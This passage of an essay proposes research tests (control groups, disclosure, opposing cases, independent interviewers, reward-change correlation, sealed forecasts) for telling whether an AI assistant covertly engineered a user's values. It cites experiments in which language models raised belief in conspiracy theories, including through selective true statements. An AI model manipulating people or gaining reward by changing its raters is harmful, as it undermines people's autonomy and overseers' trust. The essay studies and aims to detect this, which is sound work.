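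If the same number of people had changed in both groups, the assistant would probably not be responsible for the average change. But people without the assistant may have friends who use it, or may start using a competitor, and either would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it is.

The 22 changes could still be good ones, since a cookery course that taught people to enjoy food might produce the same figures. To learn more, the researchers show everyone in the assistant group how the assistant influenced them. They go through the messages that were most effective in earlier tests and explain what the developers rewarded the assistant for. A week later, they ask about the diet again. The table gives two possible results.

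| People who say the diet no longer matters | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 12 | 12 |
| With the assistant, before disclosure | 34 | 34 |
| With the assistant, after disclosure | 31 | 15 |
| Number above the baseline after disclosure | 19 | 3 |

In version A, 19 of the 22 extra changes remain, so most of the assistant's effect did not depend on people being unaware of it. In version B, only 3 remain, which is too few to distinguish from none (the confidence interval runs from about −6 to 12). Most of the effect in version B seems to have depended on people not knowing how the assistant had influenced them, which is good evidence of covert influence.

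Both results have other possible explanations. People in version A may have kept their new view because the conditioning was thorough, or because they had defended it aloud and didn't want to back down. People in version B may have given up a sound view because they disliked learning that a machine had influenced them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that a source's reputation can matter in this way. The model argued for the consensus view among economists and was instructed not to make up evidence, but it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

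A third group would help to interpret version B. Its members would read a balanced leaflet about diet and health, and the researchers would then explain in similar detail how it had influenced them. If about half of those who had changed their minds also returned to their earlier views, disclosure would seem to make people reject a change even when the influence behind it was fair.

The subtraction also assumes that the 12 people without the assistant would give the same answer if asked again. Some people will change their answers whatever anyone tells them, so the researchers should ask both groups a second time. Even with perfect data, neither version would show whether people are better off without the diet.

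### Hearing the best opposing case

Alice may know exactly how the assistant influenced her and still have heard only one side. Researchers could give her the strongest case for her old view, ideally written by people who hold it. If she takes it seriously and still prefers the long dinners, her new view doesn't depend on her not having heard the other side. If she goes back to her diet, the assistant probably left out something that mattered to her.

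The risk is that people follow whoever spoke last. Experiments on conspiracy theories show how large this effect can be. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which a language model argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and belief fell by about a fifth on average. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether models can be as persuasive when they argue for a conspiracy theory. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

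The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second conversation corrected the model's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because participants received both the disclosure and an opposing case, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The fall below the starting point also suggests that an opposing case can move people further than it needs to.

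A later experiment in the same paper, using newer models, had a more encouraging result. Corrections again reversed the effect of misleading conversations, but left the effect of conversations against the theories intact. So a correction can separate a change that relied on false claims from one that didn't, and doesn't necessarily return people to their old view.

A change in values may involve no false claims to correct. Because people may favour whichever side they heard last, researchers could give everyone in both groups the best case for each side, in random order, and ask for their views again a few weeks later. If the answers depend mainly on the order, the test is measuring persuasion rather than how well people's views stand up to criticism.

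### Persistence and accuracy

Another test is to ask people again after they have gone a few months without using the assistant. If Alice's interest in her diet returns, the change probably depended on regular messages. If she still doesn't care about it, the change has become part of her outlook, but that could happen however the change came about.

The effect in the 2024 conspiracy experiments lasted at least two months. Later experiments reproduced the immediate effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with a model and by 1.4 points among those who discussed an unrelated topic. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) got similar reductions whether they described the model as an AI or as an expert. A separate group, Ballot,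 van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health, apparently even though people saw them as AI.

*Just the Facts* also gives good reason to think that evidence caused most of the effect. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual conversation. Belief fell by 9.1 points when people were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. This was not clearly different from the usual conversation, but the comparison could have missed a reduction in the effect of up to about half.

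These changes lasted and seem to have rested on evidence, but a change can last without resting on evidence. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* reports an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and those people ate fewer egg salad sandwiches four months later. The false belief lasted longer than the two-month follow-up in the conspiracy experiments.

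People's approval didn't reliably track accuracy either. In the second experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o's claims scored 87 out of 100 for accuracy when it argued against conspiracy theories and 67.5 when it argued for them. It changed beliefs by about the same amount in both cases, and people rated the less accurate arguments as stronger. But across all four experiments, in conversations where the models followed their instructions, people rated the models that argued against the theories slightly higher.

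Checking each claim isn't enough to rule out manipulation. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information, it still raised belief by 4.6 points. It often did this by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context. Fact-checkers also can't tell Alice how much she should care about living longer, though they can tell her whether her salad dressing is full of sugar.

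Persistence is hard to measure because people drop out. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions. If only 20 of the 34 people who gave up the diet in the imagined trial returned after three months, and 18 of those 20 were still happy to be off it, the change would seem to have lasted in 90% of cases. But if everyone who stayed away had gone back to dieting, the true figure would be 53% (18 of 34).

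This problem arose in a follow-up reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested conversations with a language model about conspiracy theories within days of an assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to a control group each time. They later asked the same people about different events. After the Trump experiment, people who had discussed the theories with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, there was no effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. There was some evidence that whether people returned for the follow-up depended on their group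 and on what they believed after the first conversation.

### Who asks, and what people wanted earlier

All these tests rely on people's answers, which may depend on who asks. Researchers can measure this by randomly choosing whether the assistant or an independent interviewer asks each person about the diet. If 34% tell the assistant they no longer care, but only 20% tell the interviewer the same, some of the apparent change is probably in what people report rather than what they value.

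An interviewer with no stake in the answer removes one source of pressure but doesn't undo earlier influence. The interviewers in the Swedish experiments took no side, and people still defended answers they had never given. The interviewer should therefore choose when to ask, so that the question doesn't come straight after a soothing chat, and keep the assistant out of the interview.

Before the trial, researchers could also ask people which changes they would welcome and which methods they would accept. Alice might write that she would be happy to relax her diet if she learned it did little good, but not if something had comforted her until she stopped worrying. If the change fits what she said she would accept and she is glad of it afterwards, that is better evidence than either alone. If the two conflict, someone should look at how she changed, although she may have been wrong beforehand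 about a life she had never tried.

People often can't anticipate the methods a system will use, so their earlier statements may not cover what happened. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the group without the assistant is a good guide to what the assistant's users were like before they used it. The researchers could show this group the actual messages and ask whether they would accept being changed in that way. If most of them object, most of the assistant's users would probably have objected too. The group is an imperfect substitute, because six months have passed and 12 of its members have also stopped caring about the diet.

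### Whether the reward rises with the change

Developers can examine the system as well as the people. Suppose they randomly vary how the assistant replies to worried dieters. Soothing replies get an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, and 34 of every 100 people give up the diet. Plain factual replies get an average of 4.1, and 15 of every 100 give it up. Training on these ratings would favour the soothing replies, which change more people, and that is a warning sign whatever the developers intended.

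However, the higher ratings may have nothing to do with the change, since most people enjoy being soothed. To check, developers could have people who don't use the assistant rate the same replies. If this group also gives the soothing replies 4.5, people simply like them. If the group gives them only 3.6, users' higher ratings seem to depend on their having changed, so the system gains by changing the people who judge it. This comparison is rough because reading a stranger's conversation is not like having one's own.

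A link between reward and change doesn't prove that the change is bad, as the example of a good poetry teacher shows. A system can also change people without being rewarded for it, so finding no link doesn't rule out a problem. This test is most useful before release, when developers can use it to decide which kinds of reply to investigate.

### Guided reflection

A language model could also help people work out what they value before anyone measures it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents such a system. In the main study, 21 people watched simulated agents collect apples in neighbouring orchards and judged whether one of them was behaving respectfully. GPT-3.5 read their comments, guessed which features they were relying on, and suggested others they might consider. For example, it might guess that someone cared about the agent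 staying in its own orchard and ask whether picking up garbage mattered too. People could revise their comments in response.

Another model then used the whole conversation to predict how each person would judge new scenes. It scored 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions. In a study of nine people's judgements about dilemmas for self-driving cars, the scores were 65% and 53%.

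Reflection may have helped people express what they already valued, but the conversations also changed some people's definitions. Seven of the 21 participants in the orchard study revised their earlier comments, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. Everyone judged the test scenes after the conversation, so the model was predicting definitions that the conversation had helped to form. The improvement in accuracy therefore can't show how much the conversations revealed people's existing values and how much they influenced them.

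A different design could separate value updating from engineered change. Researchers would first ask people to judge some scenes, then randomly assign them to a reflective conversation with suggestions, one with only open questions, or no conversation. They would also randomly vary the suggestions. If people start to care about whatever was suggested to them, such as garbage or sharing, the suggestions are shaping their values. If people reach similar conclusions whatever the model suggests, the conversation is more likely to have clarified something they already held.

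If an assistant guides Alice's reflection on her diet and then reports that she endorses the result, it has influenced the evidence it is reporting, even if its suggestions were helpful. Someone else should ask her whether she endorses the result, and the record should include the suggestions she heard.

### Sealed forecasts

A system's forecasts of people's values can be accurate because it understands them or because it has steered them. Researchers can tell which is true if they keep the forecasts away from the system and check them against people it did not influence. A protocol for this could have six steps.

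1. Researchers fix the question, the date and the interviewer in advance.
2. A separate forecasting model predicts each person's answer with the assistant and without it.
3. An independent organisation stores the predictions, and neither the participants, the assistant nor its developers can see them.
4. The developers keep the predictions and their later scores out of the assistant's reward, memory and training data.
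5. The researchers randomly choose who goes without the assistant.
6. On the agreed date, the interviewer asks everyone, and the organisation opens and scores the predictions, starting with the people who went without.

The imagined trial shows why the last step matters. Suppose a forecaster trained on the assistant's past users predicts that every dieter has a 34% chance of giving up. That matches the rate among people with the assistant, but only 12% of those without it give up. For the group without it, the forecast has an average squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.106 for a forecast of 12%. The forecaster has learned how people change with the assistant, rather than how their values would have changed without it. A good forecaster would predict about 34% with the assistant and 12% without it, a difference of 22 percentage points.

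The score needs a realistic benchmark, because nobody can predict random answers. Keswani and colleagues found that their models' error rates were 5–16% higher for people with unstable answers and decision patterns than for people with stable ones. Researchers should therefore ask some participants the same question twice in one session and compare the forecaster's errors with how much the two answers differ. They should also compare the forecaster's errors with those of a forecast that nobody will change.

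Sealing works only once for each set of predictions. If developers see the scores and then choose the version of the assistant whose users were easiest to predict, they have made the forecasts part of its objective again. Each new version needs new predictions, and preferably new participants. The protocol also becomes harder to run as more people use AI assistants, because fewer people remain uninfluenced by them.

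### Tests and rival explanations

The table shows the likely results of the seven tests if many people reported the same change as Alice. Only a comparison with people who don't use the assistant shows clearly whether users would have changed without it. The tests based on disclosure, the opposing case and people's earlier standards are the best at distinguishing change made for good reasons from engineered change.

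| Test | They would have changed anyway | The assistant gave them good reasons | The assistant engineered the change | Only their answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group without the assistant | Just as many change | Fewer change | Fewer change | Fewer report a change |
| Disclosure of how they changed | Most keep the new view | Most keep it, unless disclosure puts them off | Many drop it, unless the conditioning was thorough | Hard to predict |
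| Best opposing case | Most keep the new view | Most keep it if they had heard the main arguments | Many drop it | Hard to predict |
| Interviewer with no stake | Same answers | Same answers | Usually the same answers | Much of the change disappears |
| Persistence after use stops | Usually lasts | Usually lasts | May fade or last | Usually disappears |
| Agreement of earlier and later selves | Hard to predict | Earlier selves usually accept the method | Earlier selves usually object to the method | No real change to judge |
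| Reward rises with the change | No link expected | Possible, as with good teaching | Likely, but not certain | Likely if the answers count as ratings |
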